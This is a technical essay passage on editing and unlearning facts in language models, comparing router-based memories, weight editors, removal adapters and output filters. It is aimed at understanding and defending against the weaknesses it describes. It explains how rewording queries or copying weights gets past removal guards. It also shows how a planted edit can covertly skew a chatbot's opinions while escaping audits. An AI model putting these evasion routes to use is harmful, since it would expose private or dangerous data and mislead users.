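When edits differ in difficulty like this, the result is lower than the 54% from the simple calculation. It can be higher if later attempts are harder for the router, as when someone asks a plain question and then a follow-up that refers to the subject with a pronoun.

If 1,000 users each ask one hard question, an average of about 145 will get the base model's outdated answer, whether the misses are spread across all edits or concentrated in a few. Concentrated misses are easier to fix, because the developer can look for the edits that fail repeatedly.

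### Context, pronouns and doubt

Ma, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models*, tested how well edits work with more realistic prompts. They applied one edit at a time to Llama-2-7B-chat, now an old model, and had it write out its answers. They tested SERAC, IKE and four methods that change weights: ROME, MEMIT, MEND and KN (which alters individual neurons).

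The table gives their CounterFact results for four of the six methods. The first number is how often the new answer appeared, and the second is how often the old one did. A language model wrote the fill-in-the-blank prompts by rewording the original sentence in a longer, more roundabout way.

| Prompt | SERAC | IKE | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark rewording | 97.9% / 9.8% | 98.0% / 1.3% | 74.7% / 2.2% | 78.2% / 2.0% |
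| Fill in the blank | 1.4% / 28.6% | 97.8% / 16.8% | 66.7% / 8.1% | 73.4% / 5.5% |
| Edited prompt after a passage about the subject | 70.9% / 9.8% | 93.2% / 8.2% | 55.7% / 26.3% | 81.2% / 14.5% |
| The same, with an unrelated passage first | 42.2% / 13.9% | 98.3% / 5.0% | 51.7% / 20.8% | 79.9% / 12.0% |
| Pronoun after a passage about the subject | 5.3% / 43.4% | 83.5% / 8.7% | 21.3% / 34.9% | 39.6% / 27.3% |
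| User doubts the new answer | 9.0% / 40.8% | 1.3% / 49.3% | 16.9% / 40.7% | 24.2% / 33.9% |

SERAC handled the benchmark's own rewordings nearly perfectly but almost always failed on questions with pronouns or blanks. Ma and colleagues blame its scope classifier and suggest that SERAC could match IKE, which had the edit in every prompt, if the classifier were perfect.

Their explanation fits the pronoun results well. KN hardly ever produced the new answer, so its results roughly show how the unedited model would behave. The old answer appeared for 43.3% of pronoun prompts with KN and 43.4% with SERAC, as expected if SERAC's router almost never fired.

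On the blanks, the old answer appeared for 47.2% of prompts with KN but only 28.6% with SERAC. This suggests that the router sent a fair number of them to the counterfactual model, which had only 160 million parameters, and that this model then wrote something else. Each prompt also began with a worked example about another person, which may have caused errors in both the router and the small model. The 1.4% therefore probably exaggerates the problem for ordinary indirect questions.

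Other evidence suggests that a perfect router would not be enough. *Robust and Scalable Model Editing for Large Language Models* turned 512 CounterFact edits into questions of the form "Is it true that...?", and SERAC got every one wrong. When asked whether Boris Johnson was prime minister, it output "Boris Johnson" instead of "yes". The router had found the edit, but the counterfactual model couldn't use it. The paper attributes this to the model's small size and to overfitting on the kinds of question in its training set.

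Every method, including IKE, failed when the user doubted the new answer. Each prompt in this test gave the new answer and then a user's objection to it. In some cases the objection proposed the old answer, so some of the reversion may be the model repeating what the user had just written. IKE's fall from 98% to 1.3% is still a warning for systems that store edits as text. The edit and the objection are both text in the prompt, and Llama-2 nearly always dropped the edit after the objection.

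Ma and colleagues also had GPT-4 play a user in conversations of up to five turns about 50 facts that MEMIT had successfully edited. The edited model went back to the old answer in 38% of the conversations and rejected both the old and new answers in another 22%. They didn't run this test with a routed system, where the router might apply the edit in one turn and miss it in the next. The base model would then see "Andy Burnham" in its own earlier reply, and might repeat the name from the conversation or contradict it.

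Well-known facts were harder to edit robustly. With ROME and MEMIT, edits worked less often on reworded prompts when the subject had many Wikipedia visits or many links to other entities. Most subjects in the editing benchmarks are fairly obscure. A router may be less sensitive to how strongly the base model has learned a fact, but it has to match more nicknames and indirect descriptions for famous subjects.

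### Edits in the weights revert too

Three later studies examined weight editors only. In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025), Xie, Cao and colleagues studied what they call superficial editing, in which a model gives the new answer to a plain question but returns to the old one when certain text precedes the question. They tested fine-tuning, MEND, ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit and two related methods, PMET and r-ROME.

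After editing with AlphaEdit, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave the new answer to every plain prompt. It returned to the old answer in 72.5% of cases after a Wikipedia summary about the old answer, and in 34.5% after a question that mentioned the old answer. With ROME, the rates were 55.0% and 38.4%. These rates don't apply to edits in general, because the researchers built the test set from cases where edits had reverted.

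They traced the reversions to two parts of the network. In the early layers, the added text weakened the new answer at the subject's last token. In the later layers, some attention components carried information about the old answer to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word.

How far this applies to a routed system depends on where the system intervenes. SERAC's base model doesn't run once the edit is active, so its attention can't bring the old answer back, though the counterfactual model could make a similar mistake. INLAY acts on the output scores after all the layers have finished. GRACE and MEMOIR intervene inside a layer, so attention in the layers above could still favour the old answer. The added text can also affect any router that takes the whole prompt as input, a risk that weight editors don't have.

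Gu and colleagues tested AlphaEdit, UltraEdit and RLEdit, which uses reinforcement learning to train a network that computes weight changes. They edited 1,000 ZsRE facts in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then gave the model multiple-choice questions that offered both the old and the new answer. When a model writes the new answer but doesn't choose it from the options, they call this surface compliance.

| Model | Writes the new answer | Chooses it | Chooses it after a passage supporting the old answer | Chooses it after a passage supporting the new answer |
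|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 18.1% | 33.7% | 14.0% | 88.5% |
| AlphaEdit | 78.0% | 79.4% | 5.9% | 93.5% |
| RLEdit | 72.5% | 41.9% | 15.9% | 89.1% |
| UltraEdit | 58.5% | 37.3% | 14.5% | 88.9% |

RLEdit and UltraEdit increased how often the model wrote the new answer far more than how often it chose it. AlphaEdit did well on both measures, but a passage supporting the old answer reversed nearly all of its effect. The unedited model chose the new answer 88.5% of the time when given a passage that supported it, more often than any edited model did without one. This favours systems that put the edit into the prompt, provided their router finds it.

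The researchers wanted to know whether the weights had really changed, so they left out memory-based editors, which don't change them. The result therefore doesn't show how often a router would miss a multiple-choice question. The format could still cause trouble, because the options add other names to the query and an override module that can only output "Andy Burnham" can't answer with an option's letter.

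In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested nine weight editors with negated prompts. After an edit changed Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue to English, the models also completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". All nine methods failed this test on four datasets. A routed system could easily make the same mistake, because adding "not" may hardly change the prompt's embedding. The router would then select the edit as usual, and the override module would output the wrong completion. A capable base model with the edit in its prompt as text has a better chance, since it can process the negation together with the fact.

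Weight edits also revert, but usually gradually. The edited network can still produce either the old or the new answer, and each piece of context changes how likely each one is. In most routed systems, the edit has no effect once the score falls below the threshold, however strong the correction is above it. ALOE is an exception because its gates are gradual. This difference is why SERAC was much better than ROME on mild rewordings and much worse on pronouns in the tests by Ma and colleagues.

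A missed activation is at least easier to diagnose than a weight edit that reverts. The developer can look up the router's score for the failed query and add the query's wording to the memory. A reverted weight edit has no comparable score, and repairing it means changing the weights again, which can make the model less likely to choose the edited answers. When Gu and colleagues replaced AlphaEdit's 1,000 new facts with other answers and then restored them, the model chose the restored answers only 56.8% of the time, down from 79.4% after the first round.

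### What it costs to miss fewer questions

The simplest remedy is to store or train on more wordings of each edit. Fang and colleagues suggest storing several keys per edit in HoReN so that reordered questions still match it. But with five keys instead of one, an unrelated query can trigger the edit by mistake in up to five times as many regions, or fewer if the regions overlap. The kind of wording also matters. When Ma and colleagues added longer contexts to ROME's editing step, its success rate rose from 55.6% to 71.8% when a passage about the subject came first, but fell slightly when the edit was doubted.

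Lowering the threshold catches more questions of every kind, but it is also the remedy most likely to cause false activations. Suppose a lower threshold raises the share of hard in-scope questions that the router catches from 85.5% to 95%, while false activations rise from 0.4% to 2%. If 1,000 of 100,000 queries concern edits and all of those are hard, the router catches 95 more of them and wrongly activates on 1,584 more of the other queries. This may be acceptable with WISE, where a false activation often does no harm, but it would not be worthwhile with SERAC.

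Sometimes no threshold helps. Singh used a second network to check whether a retrieved edit matched the query, and raised the required confidence from 0.85 to 0.97. This changed no decisions, because the network already assigned the wrong matches more than 97% confidence. The gap between the best match and the next-best ones, which INLAY's margin test uses, was more informative. A router could also use this gap to accept a weak match when all other edits in memory match much less well.

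A better router, such as SERAC's cross-attention version, can reduce both kinds of error at the cost of more computing time.

Checking each reasoning step helps with questions that need the edited fact only at an intermediate step, as it did in MeLLo and INLAY's step-by-step version. But each check can also cause a false activation. At a rate of 0.4% per check, a five-step question has about a 2% chance of at least one, if the checks are independent. A wrong answer at an early step also misdirects all the later ones.

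A related remedy is to work out what the user is asking before the router runs. Ma and colleagues had a model reduce each long prompt to a short statement of the fact it required. They tested this only with ROME:

| Prompt | ROME alone | Edited model extracts the question | GLM-4 extracts the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill in the blank | 67.0% | 41.7% | 70.4% |
| Pronoun after a passage | 21.0% | 45.2% | 67.0% |
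| User doubts the new answer | 16.9% | 75.5% | 51.3% |

A router would probably benefit even more, because it handles short questions that name their subject best. But the extraction has to be accurate. If it turns "Who was prime minister when the bridge opened?" into "Who is the prime minister?", the router will match the wrong question even if it works correctly. And if the edit is mistaken, removing the user's doubts from the question means that a user who rightly objects will get the same answer again.

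The system can also check the output. MeLLo already compares its intermediate answers with the closest edit. Applied to the whole reply, such a check could catch missed activations in stories and code, where the request gave the router little to match with an edit. A draft that contains "Prime Minister Keir Starmer walked into the classroom" is much closer to the Burnham edit than the request for a story was. However, the user would have to wait for the check to finish before seeing the text, and the check would add a new source of false activations. Starmer's name is correct in an answer about who was prime minister in 2025, but a check triggered by the name alone would replace it with Burnham's.

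## Old knowledge that remains under the correction

When a router misses the Burnham edit, the user sees "Keir Starmer" because the base model still holds the old answer. This failure is tolerable for a correction. The developer wants the new answer to appear, but the old one is still useful because Starmer remains the right answer for 2025.

Removing knowledge is a different aim from correcting it. If a model has memorised a private person's home address or the steps for growing a dangerous virus, the developer needs that information to be unobtainable, and what the model outputs instead hardly matters.

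Interception alone can't prevent someone from extracting old information, such as an address, because the base model's weights stay the same. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the module and ask for the address. People who can only send queries can keep rewording the question until the router misses a wording. A router that catches 99% of wordings is excellent for a correction, but someone who tries a few hundred may well get the address.

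### A removal adapter with a detector

Some researchers use interception for removal anyway. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *On Large Language Model Continual Unlearning*, pair a low-rank adapter that withholds answers with a detector that determines how strongly to apply it. Their system, O³, leaves the base model frozen and computes

output = Wh + w(x) · BAh

where w(x) is a weight between 0 and 1 for the query x. The adapter learns to respond to the questions it should block with random answers or "I don't know".

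The detector is a separate, smaller language model, RoBERTa-large. At each layer, it computes one score by comparing the query with the removal data as a whole and with the most similar single example. The system then measures how far the list of scores lies from the boundary of a sphere fitted around the removal data's own scores, and converts that distance into w(x).

O³ trains the same adapter on each removal request as it arrives. To stop a new request from undoing an old one, it adds a penalty that pushes the columns of the adapter's matrix B for the new request to be perpendicular to those for the previous one. In a test on classifying users' queries, accuracy on the data the model should keep was 97.0% with the penalty and 21.8% without it.

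The main test used TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. The researchers first taught LLaMA-2-7B about all the authors, then removed its knowledge of some of them in three rounds. The table gives accuracy in percent after the third round. Gradient ascent trains the model to make the right answers less likely, and SOPO fine-tunes the whole model on replacement answers.

| Method | Removed authors, training questions | Removed authors, held-out questions | Other invented authors | Real authors | World facts |
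|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 85.3 | 90.0 | 85.8 | 89.0 | 86.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 17.1 | 14.2 | 19.0 | 0 | 0 |
| SOPO | 34.5 | 40.0 | 80.2 | 86.7 | 84.2 |
| O³ | 15.5 | 19.7 | 84.9 | 88.8 | 86.1 |

O³'s score of 15.5% on the removed authors is probably close to the lowest this test can give, because a model ruined by gradient ascent still scored 17.1%. O³ trained 20 million parameters instead of 6,758 million and needed no examples of what to keep. O³ did much worse on classifying users' requests, where the model still got about 41% of the removed material right after three rounds.

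The gradual weight matters. When Gao and colleagues replaced it with a switch that turns the adapter fully on or off, accuracy on removed science questions was 38.0% instead of 9.3%. But the gradual weight may also affect unrelated queries. The published formula is

w(x) = σ(10 · (1 − |p − p′|))

where σ is the same function as in Engram's gate. For a typical removal query, p and p′ are about equal, so w(x) is almost 1. For an unrelated query, one of them is near 0 and the other near 1, which gives σ(0), or 0.5. Taken literally, the adapter is therefore never less than half on. Gao and colleagues write that it makes more sense to detach the adapter when the weight is low, so their program may do that. If it doesn't, O³ gives up the guarantee that unrelated queries go to the unmodified base model, although the scores on real authors and world facts suggest little harm in practice.

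Turning the adapter off restores the original model, which scored 85.3% on the removed authors. Gao and colleagues argue that exact removal is often unnecessary and impractical. A company that serves a closed model could secretly keep using the old version even after removing the knowledge from its weights, so outsiders need proof of what is running whether the company retrains the model or uses O³. Cryptographic methods could in principle provide that proof in both cases. For open models, Gao and colleagues suggest that developers leave the data out of the next version, and that users apply O³ when, for example, knowledge becomes outdated.

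The first argument is fair, but it doesn't cover theft. A thief who copies O³ gets everything, including the original weights trained on the data that retraining would have left out. The example of outdated knowledge is a case of correction, where keeping the old answer does little harm.

### Simple filters as a baseline

Guards much simpler than O³ can score well on the same kind of test. In *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024) tested prompt instructions and filters on the input or output, none of which change the weights.

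In one test, models were instructed to answer as if they had never known the *Harry Potter* books, and GPT-4 rated how much their answers revealed about the series. The instruction halved Llama-2-7B's score and worked better on larger models. But the instruction preceded every query, including unrelated ones, and Llama-2-7B's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell from 0.577 to 0.189. IKE had a similar problem when the new fact was in every prompt.

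On TOFU, the instruction had no effect, so the researchers filtered the model's answers instead. The table gives the share of questions about removed authors that the system refused, and then the share of other questions it answered correctly.

| Filter | 1% of authors removed | 5% removed | 10% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.95 / 0.998 | 0.975 / 0.996 | 0.922 / 0.995 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, asked directly | 0.825 / 0.753 | 0.995 / 0.099 | 0.925 / 0.212 |
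| LLaMA-2-7B with a trained classifier | 0.97 / 0.99 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.97 / 0.93 |
| Search for the author's name | 1.0 / 1.0 | 0.94 / 1.0 | 0.92 / 1.0 |

LLaMA-2-7B without extra training was a poor filter, because at 5% it blocked nearly everything. The search for names did about as well as GPT-4, but only because nearly every TOFU question names its author. A follow-up such as "Where does she live?" could get past the search if the answer didn't repeat the name. TOFU is therefore as easy a test for a removal system's router as ZsRE is for an editing system's, and O³'s results on TOFU need the same caution.

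Removing dangerous knowledge was harder. WMDP is a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computers. An output filter is useless when the output is a single letter, so Thaker and colleagues filtered the questions instead. Accuracy on the biology questions fell from 63.7% to 47.5%, still well above the 25% expected from guessing. RMU, which changes the model's weights, lowered it to 31.2%. But RMU also halved accuracy on ordinary virology questions, which cover legitimate knowledge close to the dangerous kind, from 52.4% to 25.9%. The filter lowered that accuracy only to 48.2%.

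All these results assume a user who asks plain questions and doesn't adapt them after a refusal. That assumption may hold for most people who are curious about a stranger, but not for someone trying to build a weapon.

Thaker and colleagues also argue that filters suffice more often than critics think. Once a developer has published the weights, removing knowledge from them achieves little because nobody can recall the old copies. If the developer keeps the weights private and offers the model only through an interface, users see only its outputs, which a filter can control. Changing the weights doesn't guarantee removal either, since researchers have recovered knowledge from models after fine-tuning meant to erase it.

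The argument leaves out a developer who wants to publish a model for the first time. That developer can still remove knowledge from the weights before the release, and a filter could not replace this step because anyone who downloads the model can run it without the filter. For a model that users can reach only through an interface, Thaker and colleagues suggest a sensible compromise, which is to hide the data with an instruction in the prompt until the developer has had time to fine-tune the model.

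### Keeping facts out of the weights from the start

Deleting a fact from an external memory removes it completely only if the weights don't hold it too. A limited-memory language model is therefore trained from the start to look facts up in a database instead of memorising them. Each entry has a subject, a relation and an answer, such as "United States, capital, Washington, D.C." If a developer deletes an entry, the weights should not hold an older answer.

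Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, tested whether a model with 382 million parameters could still recall facts from its weights after they were deleted from its database. They asked each question with the database intact, with the fact deleted, and with the fact deleted and lookup switched off. A correct answer in the last condition must come from the weights. The model answered correctly in that condition for 0.11% of 12,228 deletions, or about 13 cases.

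More answers survived through the database itself, because other entries sometimes led to the same answer even after the researchers deleted a fact and every version of it under another name. After they deleted the capital of the United States, for example, the model retrieved "Government of United States, seat of government, Washington, D.C." and answered correctly. The table compares the model's public database with small ones that the researchers built to make deletion harder.

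| Database | Correct before deletion | Still correct after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Public database, 54.6 million entries | about 46% | 0.7% |
| Each fact once | about 33% | 3.7% |
| Facts stored under other names | about 33% | 6.2% |
| Similar facts with different answers added | about 46% | 7.2% |
| Other routes to the same answer added | about 33% | 13.6% |

The result in the last row is worse than it looks, because the model originally answered only a third of those questions correctly. The 13.6% is therefore about two fifths of its original accuracy.

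Even the databases that held each fact only once still kept 3.7%. This may be partly because the lookup is set to return the closest entry even when none is similar enough to the question. In a database of 100 to 240 facts, that entry will sometimes have the same answer by chance. A lookup that could return nothing would probably leak less.

The 0.11% is good evidence that ordinary questions don't draw deleted facts out of these weights, but weaker evidence that the weights contain no trace of them. The model learned to rely on lookups, so it may fail to use something it has partly memorised, and Raeesi and Roed didn't try to extract facts by further training. A larger model would also have more capacity to memorise. The main limitation is that a model must be trained this way from the beginning, so the method can't help a developer whose ordinary model has already memorised an address.

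The surviving routes are a problem for correction too. A developer might replace Starmer with Burnham in the entry for the prime minister and overlook another entry that names Starmer as head of the British government. Raeesi and Roed suggest deleting every entry whose embedding is close to the deleted one. This would remove more of the leftover entries, but it could also delete true facts with similar embeddings, such as the largest city in the United States.

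### Blocking a name instead of correcting a fact

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT would not write the name "David Mayer". According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, the chatbot stopped partway through its answer, deleted the text and showed an error message. OpenAI said that "one of our tools mistakenly flagged this name" and fixed the problem within days.

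The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* lists David Faber, Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain among the other names that still triggered the error. According to another report in the AI Incident Database, an OpenAI spokesman declined to discuss individual cases but said that ChatGPT may withhold some information about people to protect their privacy.

OpenAI didn't explain how the tool worked, but an answer that stops in the middle is what one would expect from a filter that searches the output for a name. Such a filter needs no change to the model, and it is very hard to get past by rewording the question, because it acts on the answer. However, it can't distinguish people who share a name. Several people are called David Mayer, as a third report in the AI Incident Database points out, and the block applied to all of them. It also stopped every harmless sentence that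 contained the name.

The same trade-off had come up in April 2024, when the European privacy group noyb complained to Austria's data protection authority that ChatGPT gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure. Fortune (2024) identified him as the privacy campaigner Max Schrems. The GDPR, the European data protection law, requires personal data to be accurate and gives people the right to have errors corrected. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can't correct it* (2024), OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date, and that it could block prompts containing his name only by blocking all information about him.

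An edit memory is a middle ground between these options. It could store the right date, apply it when someone asks when Schrems was born, and leave other questions about him to the base model. The router would have to tell apart questions about the same person, which is the task routers do worst. It would also have to recognize when his birth date comes up in the middle of a requested biography. But such a correction is technically possible, even for a company that can't locate the error in its model's weights.

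A correction that leaves the old knowledge in the model might not satisfy the complainants. In March 2025, noyb filed a second complaint, in Norway, after ChatGPT falsely told a man that he had murdered two of his children. ChatGPT later began searching the web to answer questions about people and stopped repeating the story. noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) argues that this is not enough, because the GDPR covers data that a company processes internally as well as data that it shows to users. The group wants the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the false output and fine-tune the model.

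If regulators accept that argument, no system that leaves the base model unchanged could fully comply. But it is still only one side's argument, and it has a factual problem: a model can invent a story as it writes, without having stored it, which leaves no record to delete. Jansen's *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (October 2026) reports that Ireland's Data Protection Commission is now handling the Norwegian complaint.

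### Who can read, undo and write edits

A separate memory gives the developer more control over corrections than weight editing does. The developer can list the edits, check which one changed a given answer, and undo it exactly, as SoLA does by deleting a key and INLAY by deleting a row. After a weight edit, the developer can inspect only billions of slightly different weights. The advantage is smaller for WISE and MEMOIR, whose edits share weights.

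When an edit is meant to remove a secret, being easy to undo is a weakness, because anyone who can delete the memory entry can recover the secret. The memory may also contain the secret, since a filter that searches answers for a private address has to store the address in some form. A list of blocked names likewise reveals who is on it, and users worked out part of OpenAI's list by trying names. These risks are smaller when a provider offers the model only through an interface, because users can't read the memory or switch it off, but the provider still has to guard the memory as carefully as the weights.

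Control over who can add edits also matters. In SERAC, a single line such as "Topic: vaccines Sentiment: positive" was enough to change a chatbot's opinion. Mitchell and colleagues warn that malicious users could exploit this to "amplify particular viewpoints". High locality makes such an edit harder to notice, because someone who tests the chatbot on a thousand other topics will see the base model's normal answers.

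However, an auditor with access to the memory can read that line, whereas an opinion that a developer has trained into the weights leaves no such record. This favours edits stored as text over vectors and adapters, which an auditor can't read. It would also help to record who added each edit, when, and on what evidence, and to require a second person's approval. If ordinary users can submit corrections, their edits should apply only to their own conversations until someone has checked them, so that one user's mistake doesn't affect the answers others get.

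### Training the edits into the base model

To stop SERAC's memory from growing without limit, Mitchell and colleagues suggest emptying it from time to time through self-distillation. The developer treats the whole corrected system as a teacher, makes a copy of the base model as the student, and trains the student to give the teacher's answers. A natural loss for this is

L = average over queries x of KL(p_teacher(· | x) ‖ p_student(· | x))

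where KL divergence measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. The student then becomes the new base model, and the memory starts again from empty.

This would limit the memory's size, and questions about the merged edits would no longer depend on a router. The student could also use its full ability to answer those questions. It might combine two edits to answer one question, which SERAC can't do, though weight editors' poor results on MQuAKE are a reason for doubt.

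But the student would learn the teacher's mistakes too. For every question the router missed, it would learn the outdated answer. A false activation, which the developer could previously undo by deleting an entry, would become part of the weights. The student would also learn to write clumsy letters like the one SERAC's small counterfactual model wrote to the prime minister. The developer could avoid some of this by checking the teacher's answers first, or by having the base model write them with the right edit in its prompt.

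The larger drawback is weaker locality, because after the merge even unrelated queries run through changed weights. The loss function preserves unrelated answers only to the extent that the training queries represent them. If one query in 1,000 concerns an edit, a sample of 100,000 ordinary queries contains only 100 about the new facts, so the developer would have to add more of these while keeping enough of the others. The usual tests could also miss any damage, as they did with the LoRA edits that Anand studied. Distillation might do less damage than those edits, because it also trains the model on queries whose answers should stay the same.

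Mitchell and colleagues present the idea as future work and report no experiment on it, so they give no estimate of how much locality a merge would lose. If a developer merges edits every month, the losses could add up as they do in sequential editing. As a precaution, the developer could start each merge from the original base model instead of the latest student. They would then have to keep every old edit, but only on disk, where it can't trigger a false activation.

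Merging would bring the system closer to removing the old answer, because a thief could no longer leave out the module that corrects it. It wouldn't guarantee removal, because the student starts as a copy of the base model and may retain traces of the old answer. A developer who keeps the original weights to repeat or undo the merge also keeps everything they contain.
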